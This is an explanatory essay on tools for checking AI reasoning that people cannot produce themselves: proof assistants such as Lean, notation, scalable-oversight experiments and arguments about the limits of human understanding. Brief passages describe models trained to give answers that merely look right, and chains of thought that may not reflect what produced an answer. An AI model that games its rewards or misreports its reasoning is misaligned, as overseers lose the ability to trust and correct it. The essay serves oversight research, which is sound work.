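# Notation, Proof Assistants and Instruments as Aids to Checking Superhuman AI Reasoning

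## What it means to check reasoning you could not produce

AI systems now produce proofs, programs and scientific arguments that the people who receive them could not have found and cannot read in full. An overseer, the person responsible for judging whether to accept an AI system's output or reasoning, still has to decide about such work. Research on how to help overseers draws on computer science, experiments with human judges, and the history of aids that people built for similar problems, from written numerals to the microscope. Much of it starts from the old observation that checking an answer can take far less work than finding it.

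### Finding and checking

A factorization from 1903 shows how large the difference can be. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list which implied that 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is prime, meaning that it is not the product of two smaller whole numbers. The mathematician Édouard Lucas later announced that his calculations pointed the other way, but his method could not produce the factors. On October 31, 1903, Frank Nelson Cole gave them to the American Mathematical Society:

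2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

*On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903) describes a long search. Cole first drew up a table of "quadratic remainders", numbers that each rule out about half of the candidates for a factor. He used them to sift the first sixteen million whole numbers and found no factor. He then tried to write 2^67 − 1 as a difference of two squares, x² − y², because any such difference splits into the factors x − y and x + y. By working out which remainders x could leave on division by various small numbers, he thinned the candidates until he reached x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783, whose difference and sum are the two factors. The historian Leo Corry concludes in *Hunting Prime Numbers* that Cole did all of this by hand. It is uncertain how long the work took, because the famous figure of "three years of Sundays" comes only from a later writer,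 E. T. Bell, whose stories historians tend to distrust.

Checking the result takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some careful addition, perhaps an hour's work. The checker does not need to understand quadratic remainders or trust Cole. The check does depend on positional numerals, in which a digit's place determines its value, because they break a multiplication too large to do in one step into many steps small enough to do from memory.

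Lucas had also announced that 2^89 − 1 was composite, but in 1911 R. E. Powers, a railroad employee with a calculating machine, found it to be prime. A reader in 1903 could not tell from Lucas's word alone which of his two claims was correct, but Cole's factors proved the one that was. Computer scientists use the word "witness" for a piece of information, such as these factors, that lets anyone confirm a claim without repeating the search that produced it.

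Some results come without a witness. Lucas tested whether 2^127 − 1 is prime by moving pawns on a board of 127 by 127 squares, a calculation that took an estimated 170 to 300 hours. According to Corry, he ran it once, kept no permanent record of the intermediate results, and wrote only that he thought he had proved the number prime. Anyone who doubted him had to repeat the calculation. How much work it takes to check a result therefore depends a good deal on what the finder leaves behind, and also on exactly which claim is being checked. Cole believed that his two factors were themselves prime, but multiplying them together gives no evidence of that.

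### What an overseer may want to establish

"Checking" has at least four aims. An overseer may want to know whether a claim is true, whether the argument for it is valid (each step follows from what came before), why the claim holds, or whether the argument given is the one that led the system to its answer. A tool may serve one of these aims without serving the others.

A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is invalid. Lucas published several proofs of a test for primes that uses the Fibonacci numbers, and all of them contained mistakes. The test was sound, however, and Robert Carmichael gave a correct proof in 1913. Trying the test on known primes would not have revealed the mistakes in Lucas's proofs, but a close reading should have. A valid argument can also reach a false conclusion if it starts from a false assumption.

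Checking a result can confirm that it is true without explaining why. Multiplying Cole's factors shows that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but it does not indicate why this number is composite when 2^61 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 are prime.

Suppose Cole had found the factors by luck and made up his account of the search afterwards. The arithmetic would come out the same, and a mathematician might not much care. The overseer of an AI system often should care how an answer was produced, because approving one answer usually means relying on the system for many later answers that nobody will look at. Take a model that flags companies for breaking the law. Its record on past cases is some guide to new ones if it flags companies for the reasons it gives. But if it is responding to the industry a company belongs to, it may have the same record so far and still go badly wrong on the next company. Many models write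 a chain of thought, a text produced while working towards an answer, but an overseer needs separate evidence to know whether this text records what caused the answer.

### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight both for the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks people could not do or judge unaided and for methods meant to address it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes it in computer science terms, as a weak verifier checking the output of a much more powerful system. In that paper's example, developers train a language model to decide from hundreds of pages of records which laws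 a company has violated, answering yes or no for each law. A human expert could check the answers by reading all the records, but that is a great deal of work for one training example. If the developers instead reward answers that merely look right, they train the model to produce more such answers. Proposed methods try to get a reliable verdict from a small amount of human effort, for instance by having two AI systems debate in front of a judge. These methods are still mostly a subject of research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

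### Proof assistants

Mathematics has a well-developed tool for checking arguments that a person did not produce. A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step. The one that mathematicians use most is Lean, together with Mathlib, its human-reviewed library of definitions and theorems. Cole's result takes three lines of Lean:

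```
theorem cole :
  2^67 - 1 = 193707721 * 761838257287   -- the statement
  := rfl                                -- the proof, which the kernel checks
```

The second line is the formal statement, the exact claim the proof must establish. The third line is the proof. The word `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", means that both sides compute to the same value. The kernel, which the code mentions only in a comment, is the small program inside Lean that takes the statement and the proof and accepts or rejects them. If anyone changes a digit of either factor, the kernel rejects this proof.

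The kernel can be small because Lean first translates what a person typed into a much simpler core language. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes this step in detail. A small kernel helps because people are more likely to get a short program right. Users must still trust slightly more than the kernel's own code, because the kernel uses an outside software library called GMP for arithmetic on very large numbers. Lean's *Natural numbers* counts GMP as part of the trusted code.

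A pocket calculator with enough digits could have confirmed Cole's product. Adam Marblestone points out in the magazine Asterisk that a calculator cannot check a proof that the square root of two is irrational. That requires following a chain of reasoning, which a proof assistant can do. Proofs in serious mathematics run to thousands or millions of lines instead of the single word `rfl`, but the kernel's task is the same.

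It also doesn't matter who or what wrote those lines. Lean users routinely use "tactics", programs that construct parts of a proof automatically, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody has to trust them, because whatever they construct must still pass the kernel. The same is true of a proof written by an AI system, so the way it was found can be opaque as long as the checking is sound. The checking depends heavily on the kernel, however, and kernels have had bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends exporting a proof and running it through several independent checkers, reasoning that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in the rest.

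People still have to check the statement. Lean keeps the statement of a theorem strictly apart from its proof, whereas people tend to call both "the theorem", as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard observes in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to the Lean reference manual, the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. The three lines above, for example, use subtraction on Lean's natural numbers, which never goes below zero, so 5 − 10 equals 0. This does not affect Cole's equation, but a reader who did not know the convention could misread a different one.

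A proof assistant establishes that a proof is valid, and also that its conclusion is true if the statement is the right one and the axioms are acceptable. It does not explain the proof. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they were still looking forward to an account of its ideas.

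### A question that experiments can answer

Whether people can check advanced AI reasoning is too vague a question to answer without specifying a task, a tool and a time limit. Researchers can then test whether people accept wrong answers less often with the tool than without it in that time, and whether the benefit lasts as the system grows more capable.

Let W(T, t) be the share of wrong answers that people accept when they have tool T and time t, and W(0, t) the share they accept with the same time and no tool. The tool helps if W(T, t) is smaller than W(0, t) and people do not reject many more right answers when they use it. The second condition is necessary because an overseer who rejects everything has a W of zero and is useless. The benefit lasts if W(T, t) remains smaller than W(0, t) when a stronger system supplies the answers.

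Bowman and colleagues used an experimental design called sandwiching, first proposed by Ajeya Cotra, which can measure something close to people's ability to check reasoning they could not produce. Researchers choose a task at which a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts then work with the model without expert help, and experts score the result at the end. In the first trial of the design, an answer key replaced the experts, and participants' only tool was conversation with the model. In one of the two tasks, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. People using the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial was small, with results from four people on each task.

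Those scores measure overall accuracy, which can rise because people defer to a model that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam-style factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the original success might have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and the model's when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In one of the team's own experiments, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

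The question therefore has to be about wrong answers in particular. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on questions where the model had low confidence, separating those it got right from those it got wrong. Seeing the model's two leading candidate answers raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant gain. Two thirds of the extra correct answers came from questions with no error to catch, so the pooled rise from 28% to 38% overstates how well people caught the model's errors.

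Other ways of presenting help do less damage. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judging factual claims saw the evidence a model had gathered but not its verdict. When the model's verdict was correct, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5%. The second difference was again too small to show that the aid helped people catch the model's mistakes, but the aid did avoid misleading them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) goes further and says assistance has to make errors easier to detect, which may require evidence, tests or smaller subtasks that people can verify for themselves.

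Cole's multiplication meets that standard. A careful person with a pencil and an hour will almost never accept a false factorization, however clever the searcher who proposed it. Few of the answers that overseers have to judge are so easy to check, and opinions differ on how far new tools could change that. The missing-tools view is that people fail to check advanced AI reasoning mainly because they lack suitable notations, software and instruments. The fixed-limits view is that limits of human memory, speed or concepts will remain whatever tools people build, so any tool can help only up to a point. The certificate view is that a machine-checked proof of the right statement is enough even if no person understands the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) takes a similar position, proposing that the verifier check the answer and the human check the question.

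## The view that people lack tools, not ability

The missing-tools view is much older than AI. In the 1670s the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz was planning a written language, the "universal characteristic", that would let people check any argument as mechanically as they check a sum. He thought disputes dragged on because ordinary words are ambiguous and because examining a long argument properly can take weeks. In the new language, every fallacy would show up as a mistake in calculation. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012), a translation of a 1901 study, quotes a scene he imagined in which two philosophers who disagree sit down with pens and abacuses, and someone says, "Let us calculate!" Leibniz expected this language to strengthen the mind far more than lenses had strengthened the eye.

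### Arguments as calculations

Notes that Leibniz made in April 1679 show how the calculation might go. He gave each concept a positive and a negative number, and combined concepts by multiplying. If "animal" is +13 −5 and "rational" is +8 −7, then "man", which he defined as a rational animal, is +104 −35. The reader can check that every man is an animal without thinking about men or animals, by dividing 104 by 13 and 35 by 5. Both divisions come out exactly, so the statement holds. If "rational" were +10 −7 instead, "man" would be +130 −35. Both numbers are divisible by 5, which in this system means the concept contradicts itself.

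Leibniz had made up these numbers for the example. He admitted that he could not yet supply the true ones, and although he thought a few well-chosen people could finish the project in five years, nobody ever has. His scheme made checking easy by moving the hard work into the choice of numbers. An overseer who uses a proof assistant faces a similar difficulty in choosing the formal statement.

Leibniz's more modest claims about notation are easier to defend. When his friend Tschirnhaus complained that new symbols only made the sciences harder, Leibniz replied that people could have said the same when Arabic numerals replaced Roman ones. He also pointed out that some notations let readers derive what they would have to memorize in others. Schoolchildren learn 3 × 3 = 9 by heart, but in binary they could work it out by shifting and adding (11 × 11 = 11 + 110 = 1001).

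Leibniz also hoped to find quick tests for arguments, like casting out nines, an old test for multiplication. To use it, a person adds up the digits of each number, then the digits of the result, until a single digit remains. Cole's two factors of 2^67 − 1 both reduce to 1, so their product, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, must also reduce to 1, and it does. The test takes about a minute. It misses some mistakes, such as two digits in the wrong order, but it catches most random ones.

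General advice about careful reasoning did not impress Leibniz. He compared Descartes's rules of method to telling someone who is crossing a bridge at night to walk straight ahead, when the person needs a parapet on each side. Calculating with signs provides that parapet, but, as Couturat explains, people who calculate stop thinking about what the signs mean. Leibniz accepted this because nobody could finish a long calculation while keeping every definition in mind.

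Two centuries later the German logician Gottlob Frege, in *Begriffsschrift* (1879), took up a smaller version of the project. He wanted to know how much of arithmetic follows from logic alone. That required proofs without gaps, and he found ordinary language too imprecise for them. His "concept-script" leaves out everything that doesn't affect what can be inferred. He meant it mainly to test whether a chain of inferences is valid and to expose any unnoticed assumptions.

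Frege compared ordinary language to the eye and his logical notation to a microscope. The eye is far more versatile, but not sharp enough for some scientific work. A microscope suits that work perfectly and is therefore useless for anything else. He thought Leibniz had perhaps overrated notation and certainly underestimated the difficulties, and he proposed to advance one field at a time. He also limited himself to a single rule of inference to keep the foundations simple, and expected people to add shortcuts later. Proof assistants have a similar division between a small kernel and the tactics that save users work.

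Frege's version of the view is more cautious than Leibniz's, and proof assistants have largely confirmed it. He promised that his method would show more clearly whether a proof is valid, but not that readers would find the proof enlightening or that the method would suit arguments about history or politics.

### What good notation does for the reader

In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the philosopher and mathematician A. N. Whitehead argued that much of the work in any piece of reasoning is routine, and that good notation turns this work into a habit, which leaves people's limited attention free for harder problems. He wrote that notation "in effect increases the mental power of the race" and that symbols let people take steps in reasoning "almost mechanically by the eye", in passages reproduced in Synechepedia's *Notes on An Introduction to Mathematics*.

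The identity behind Cole's search for factors is a small example of how notation saves thought. Multiplying out (x − y)(x + y) gives x² + xy − xy − y², and anyone who has learned algebra sees the middle terms cancel without thinking about it. Whitehead compared deliberate thought to a cavalry charge, which an army can make only a few times in a battle and should save for decisive moments. An overseer who has to think hard about every line of a long argument will run out of attention before the end, however clever they are. Whitehead assumed that people would put the effort they saved into something harder, but an overseer might use it only to read faster.

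The computer scientist Kenneth Iverson (1979), in *Notation as a Tool of Thought*, asked what makes a notation good. He listed five properties that users of mathematics already know:

- It makes the ideas that come up in a problem easy to express.
- It is suggestive, meaning that the form of one expression leads the reader to others.
- It lets the reader set detail aside.
- It is economical, with a small vocabulary that covers many topics.
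- It lends itself to formal proof.

Iverson wanted to give mathematical notation two strengths of programming languages. A person can run an expression in a programming language to see what it produces, and the expression means the same thing in every context, whereas mathematical symbols change meaning from one author to another.

His own language, APL, was an attempt to combine all seven. Here is how it can show the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 5, with explanations on the right:

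```
      ⍳5                  the whole numbers up to 5
1 2 3 4 5
      ⌽⍳5                 the same list reversed
5 4 3 2 1
      (⍳5)+(⌽⍳5)          the two lists added place by place
6 6 6 6 6
```

Five columns that each add up to 6 make 30, which counts the sum of 1 through 5 twice, so the sum is 15. With N in place of 5, there are N columns that each add up to N + 1, so the sum is N(N + 1)/2. The reader gets the answer along with the reason for it, and can run any line to test it. Running a few cases often exposes a false formula, although it does not prove that a formula holds in general.

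Iverson also used tables to make properties visible. To check whether the order of an operation's two inputs matters, a person can print a table of its results for every pair of inputs. If the table is symmetrical about its diagonal, the order makes no difference for those inputs. The person can check the symmetry at a glance, or with one short expression that the computer evaluates, instead of comparing the results pair by pair.

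The drawback is that every new symbol and rule of grammar is something else to remember. Iverson says that a notation becomes less useful as its vocabulary and grammar grow. His worked examples give good reason to expect that readers of a better notation would catch more errors, but he does not measure whether they do.

### People and tools as one system

Notation is only one kind of help. The computer engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, described four: artifacts (physical objects, including computers), language (the concepts people think with and the symbols for them), methodology (the procedures they follow) and training (the practice that makes the rest usable). He proposed studying a trained person and these aids as a single system. In his view, a person's intellectual effectiveness "has little likelihood of being intelligence limited". People can take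 only small steps in understanding, but they can solve complex problems because their aids break them into steps of that size.

One of Engelbart's examples is a shepherd with 27 sheep. Without numbers, the shepherd has to remember what every sheep looks like and check for each one, while a shepherd who can count has to remember only one number. With such aids, a person can do what they could not do alone, though Engelbart did not claim that the aids raise anyone's native intelligence. He also expected improvements to build on one another. A better way of editing text, for instance, makes it practical to try more complicated ways of organizing an argument.

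To see how much a tool matters, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick. According to *Augmenting Human Intellect*, one short sentence took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting and 65 seconds with the brick, or 42 seconds if the writing was larger. Engelbart supposed that a civilization with only such pencils would have kept fewer records, written out fewer long arguments and ended up with different concepts. The timings show only that a clumsy tool slows writing. Engelbart said that the exercise gave "a little intuitive substantiation" to the larger idea that tools affect how people think.

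He also considered having a computer store an argument in a structure that a person could hardly understand except in tiny pieces. The computer would display whatever partial view the person asked for. A user could call up every statement that bears on one point, or replace specialist terms with their definitions. An overseer could examine a very large argument this way, one view at a time. The proposal depends on the computer translating its internal structure faithfully, which is a fair assumption about a program that sorts statements but a much riskier one about an AI system that summarizes its own reasoning.

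### Two arguments that tools have no fixed ceiling

Engelbart's framework leaves open whether better tools would eventually stop helping. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that they would not, because people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand something is to have a good explanation of it, and a mind creates and follows explanations by computing.
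2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is universal in this sense, and people also have the ability to create new explanations of any kind.
4. So if some other mind can understand a thing, only a shortage of time or memory could prevent people from understanding it too.
5. Tools, from pencils to computers, supply more of both.

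The second premise is standard computer science. The argument depends mostly on the second half of the third premise, which doesn't follow from the first half. A laptop is a universal computer, apart from its finite memory, but nobody would say that every laptop understands physics. A patient person could also carry out a proof checker's instructions by hand without learning why the theorem is true. Deutsch answers that people don't only execute instructions. They also guess at explanations and criticize them, which is how they came to understand things that didn't matter to their ancestors' survival, such as what makes stars shine. He adds that believing some part of the world is closed to human explanation is no better than believing in the supernatural. This record is impressive, but it includes only things that people managed to explain, so it can't rule out others that they never will.

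The exception for time and memory also matters a lot in practice. Reading the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years without a day off. Deutsch can reply that tools will shorten the job, and perhaps they will, but an overseer who has to decide this week gains little from being able to understand the proof in principle.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick defend a more cautious conclusion. They are replying to the idea of cognitive closure, which holds that the human mind cannot grasp the answers to certain questions. Their case, made in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) and, with Taner Edis, in *The End of Science?* (2020), comes down to four steps:

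1. Arguments for closure usually describe the limits of an unaided brain.
2. People do science with writing, mathematics, instruments, metaphors and colleagues, so the mind to judge is the brain together with these extensions.
3. Failing to grasp a theory intuitively does not prevent people from stating it correctly and using it. Quantum mechanics is a familiar case, since physicists make accurate predictions with it that nobody can comfortably picture.
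4. People can combine extensions in endless ways, and nobody can list in advance what the combinations will achieve.

They conclude that it is premature to declare any question permanently closed, which is a weaker claim than Deutsch's and easier to accept. But the third step creates a problem for the missing-tools view. If stating a theory correctly and using it is enough, people can count as having reached an answer that none of them finds intelligible, and a supporter of the certificate view would welcome that result. The second step also needs care when the extension is an AI system, because such a system, unlike a notebook, holds things its user didn't write. If an overseer's extended mind includes the system whose work is in question, the limit disappears only because the definition has changed, and the overseer is no better able to notice the system's mistakes.

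### New tools from AI itself

More recent versions of the view treat AI as a source of new tools for thought. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen contrasted handing a problem over to a machine with using a machine to change how people think. Their main example was a program for designing typefaces, built on a neural network that had learned to represent fonts as lists of numbers. They subtracted the average list for non-bold fonts from the average for bold ones, which gave them a direction in which any font becomes bolder. A user who moves a slider along that direction can see that good bold type requires preserving the spaces inside the letters as well as thickening the strokes. Carter and Nielsen hoped that people would absorb such principles from the tool and think with them. Their tools were prototypes, made when AI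 systems were far weaker than they are now.

New words are another possible tool. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and AI systems divide up the world differently. If a researcher finds something inside a model that roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative and calls it "sentiment", the familiar word hides how the model's concept differs from the human one. A new word reminds people that the meaning is still partly unknown. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe the model's concept in existing words, but they point out how hard conversation would be if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. Short words are also easier to combine, as in "houseboat".

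Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers, and the researchers train only the embedding of the new word. Each training example contains a prompt x that uses the word, a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋. Training looks for the embedding E that makes the following average as small as possible:

average of L(x, y₊, y₋) over all the examples

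Here L is a penalty that falls as the model comes to favor the preferred response over the rejected one. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

The researchers tried this on Gemma, Google's language model. In the first experiment, they asked for responses of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. The ordinary model never met these length requirements on the test prompts, but it met them much more often when a new word replaced "ensure" in the prompt.

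In the second experiment, the researchers taught Gemma a new word for variety. The task was to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the word in the prompt, its guesses were much more varied and its chance of success was much higher.

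In both of these cases, people taught the model a concept. The third experiment is more relevant to overseers because it trained a word to represent the model's own standard for a good response. Gemma scored several of its responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained the word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, the model wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients, although the training had never included the word "not". Gemma gave the first kind of response an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2.

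That is a small but real discovery about how the model judges its own work. It seems to give rich language high marks and refusals low ones, which would be useful to anyone who relied on its scores. But the experiment measured changes in the model's behavior, not whether people who learned the word became better at predicting the model or catching its mistakes.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) came closer to translation by asking models to explain in plain English what the new words meant to them. For a word trained on incorrect answers, one explanation began "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test an explanation, the researchers put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it changed the model's behavior in the same way. Some explanations passed that test but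 still made no sense to people. They contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that look unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model. So people can use a word to control a model very effectively and still understand very little of what it means.

### What the view predicts

If people mainly lack tools, suitable tools should make them measurably better at catching wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones. If a stronger AI system eliminates that gain, further improving the tools should restore it. In Engelbart's framework, training matters as much as the tool. A short trial with first-time users, like several of the experiments on human judges so far, may therefore understate what the tool could do.

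The view also predicts that people will in time master ideas that machines found first, so that they can use them on new problems without the machine's help and teach them to others. Hewitt and colleagues cite an early sign of this from chess, where four top grandmasters learned concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero. Hewitt and colleagues also suggest that a new concept has to lie just beyond what the learner already knows, so specialists should usually master machine ideas before others do.

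Neither prediction sets a deadline, and a defender of the view can always answer a failed trial by saying that the right tool has not been invented yet. To make the view testable, the defender has to say in advance which tool should help, how much training people need and how large the gain should be. It would be strong evidence against the view if well-trained people stopped improving while their tools kept getting better, or if experts still could not use a machine's idea on their own after years of good teaching.

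## The view that some limits cannot be removed by tools

Instruments let people detect radio waves and X-rays, which no human sense registers. The fixed-limits view is that no tool can do the same for every idea, because a human mind always has to take in the result. That mind can form only certain concepts, holds few things in memory at once and works slowly. These limits are separate, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

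### Ideas that a mind cannot form

The philosopher Colin McGinn makes the best-known argument about concepts. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn sees no reason to expect human minds, which also evolved, to be free of such gaps. Being closed to a property differs from being unable to perceive it. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they can form the concept of it and build a detector. If they were closed to a property, a detector would not help, because they could not understand what it had detected.

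McGinn's main example is the question of how the brain produces consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains why brain states give rise to experiences. The alternative would be a miracle.
2. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain, so it cannot supply the concept of P.
3. Perception presents the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain experience.
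4. People form concepts of things they cannot perceive by extending what they do perceive, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. Extending what they observe in the brain gives them only more properties of the same physical kind.
5. So people have no route to the concept of P, however ordinary P may be.

McGinn adds that greater intelligence would not help if it came with the same two sources of concepts. But he thinks most closure is relative to a kind of mind. Armadillos, unlike people, cannot do arithmetic, and a mind that formed its concepts very differently from ours might find the problem of consciousness easy. If an AI system were such a mind, people given its explanation would be in the monkey's position.

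McGinn built on the work of Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. In a text on chomsky.info (2020), he reasons that the same properties of mind that give people enormous scope should also limit which questions they can formulate and which they can answer. For an overseer, a limit on questions would be worse than a limit on answers, because the overseer might not notice that something was missing.

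Fodor (1983) used "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the mind's makeup limits which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, he wrote that people are either not smart enough for the mind-body problem or "smart in the wrong way". He thought these might be the same. They could be very different for someone building tools, because extra speed and memory might make up for too little intelligence but not for the wrong kind.

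Missing concepts are only one possible source of boundedness. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds limits on how a mind can combine its concepts (syntactic), which hypotheses it can come up with (abductive) and what its hardware can carry out (implementational). An overseer can often get around the abductive kind, because the AI system has already come up with the hypothesis. The other kinds apply to checking an idea as well as to finding it.

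### Representing an idea without grasping it

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) objects that McGinn conflates two meanings of "understand". People are representationally closed to something if they can never produce the true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. Either can occur without the other. Quantum mechanics may be a case of psychological closure alone, since physicists use it successfully without finding it intuitive. Conversely, astronomers had an excellent grasp of Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes around the earth, though it was false.

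A false explanation that makes sense should worry an overseer more than a true one that doesn't, because it is easier to accept. The feeling of having understood is therefore weak evidence that an AI system's argument is right.

Vlerick and Boudry conclude that McGinn has shown psychological closure at most. This is a fair criticism of the parts of his case that rely on bafflement, such as step 3. It works less well against step 4, which is about where concepts can come from. Step 4 has a different weakness, since science has often introduced concepts that don't resemble anything people perceive, again as in quantum mechanics. People can also use a concept by relying on experts or instruments to apply it.

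New notation may share the limits of the people who design it. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) asks whether mathematics is deeply limited because people ultimately formulate it in human language. Nobody has found a clear case of an AI system having an idea that people cannot represent, and it is hard to see how anyone could recognize one.

The Riemann hypothesis proof is not such a case, because every inference in Lean's core language follows one of a fairly short list of rules that people wrote. A patient person could check any single inference, but people have trouble with the whole proof because it has so many steps.

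### Hours and working memory

Even if people are universal explainers, as Deutsch believes, that concerns what they could follow eventually. At ten seconds a line, about 5,900 people would be needed to read the Riemann proof in one eight-hour day. They could check its validity this way, because each reader can judge an inference from the few earlier results it uses. But none of them would know why the theorem is true. Adding people helps much less with understanding, because one person has to see how the parts fit together.

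That person also has a small working memory. George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 for about four. Writing keeps the other items available but doesn't bring them together in the reader's mind. If a step makes sense only to someone who considers a dozen conditions together, a page listing them is of limited help.

The usual reply is that an item can be large. Experienced chess players see a familiar arrangement of several pieces as one unit, and good notation lets one symbol stand for a long expression. But people need practice to learn each new unit. If AI systems produce useful new concepts faster than people can learn them, overseers will fall behind, even though they could learn any one of those concepts.

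### Theorems with no short proof

Better notation can make proofs shorter, and mathematicians have proved something exact about how far that can go. Let |S| be the number of symbols in a theorem S, and let |π(S)| be the number of symbols in its shortest proof. Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, consider any formal theory T that is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has proofs that a program can list one after another. For every computable function f, there are infinitely many theorems S of T such that

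|π(S)| ≥ f(|S|)

So no computable function of a theorem's length, however fast it grows, sets a limit on the length of its shortest proof. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that some computable f did set a limit, so that |π(S)| < f(|S|) for every theorem S.
2. Given any sentence S, a program could calculate f(|S|), go through all the strings of symbols shorter than that, and check whether one of them is a proof of S.
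3. If it found a proof, S would be a theorem. If it found none, S would not be a theorem, because every theorem has a proof that short.
4. The program could therefore decide whether T proves any given sentence. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for a theory of this kind, so f cannot exist.

There must be infinitely many exceptions, because a program could handle a finite number with a list. The theorem applies to the standard axioms of arithmetic and of set theory, but not to some weaker theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, because a program can decide those.

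The theorem doesn't show which theorems have long proofs. Calude and Staiger emphasize that a long proof doesn't make a theorem important, and discuss infinite families of "trivially true" theorems with extremely long proofs. In a note reproduced in *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*, the mathematician Joel Spencer considered a more hopeful principle, that "short interesting theorems have short proofs". The Riemann hypothesis is short and interesting, but nobody knows yet whether it has a short proof.

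The theorem applies to machines too. No AI system can write out a proof with more symbols than there are atoms in the universe, so no overseer will ever receive one. The difficult proofs for an overseer are those too long for a person to read but short enough for a computer to store.

Some true sentences have their shortest proofs in that range. One example is "T has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols", which stays short even for a huge n because a number in binary takes few digits. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) reports Pavel Pudlák's results that, under a suitable formalization, the length of the shortest proof of this sentence in T grows at least as fast as n/(log n)² and no faster than n, apart from constant factors. By choosing n, a logician can get a short sentence whose shortest proof has roughly any length, including lengths that a computer could handle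 and a person could not.

### How a stronger language shortens proofs

All these lengths are for proofs in T. A stronger theory may be able to prove that T has no proof of a contradiction at all. It then follows immediately that T has no such proof with a billion symbols or fewer, so a result whose proof in T would fill a library can be proved in a few pages.

Kurt Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936. First-order arithmetic has variables only for numbers, second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel stated that going up one level gives some theorems of the lower level much shorter proofs, and that no computable function limits how much shorter. He wrote that infinitely many existing proofs become shorter "by an extraordinary amount" (translation quoted in *Some more curious inferences*,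 Ketland 2005). Gödel measured a proof by its number of steps and did not publish a proof of the claim. Others proved versions that count symbols, and *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own claim.

The philosopher George Boolos found a striking example, which he published in 1987 as "A Curious Inference". In ordinary notation, it has five premises and a conclusion:

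```
f(n, 1)     = 2
f(1, x+1)   = f(1, x) + 2
f(n+1, x+1) = f(n, f(n+1, x))
D(1)
If D(x), then D(x+1)
Therefore D(f(5, 5))
```

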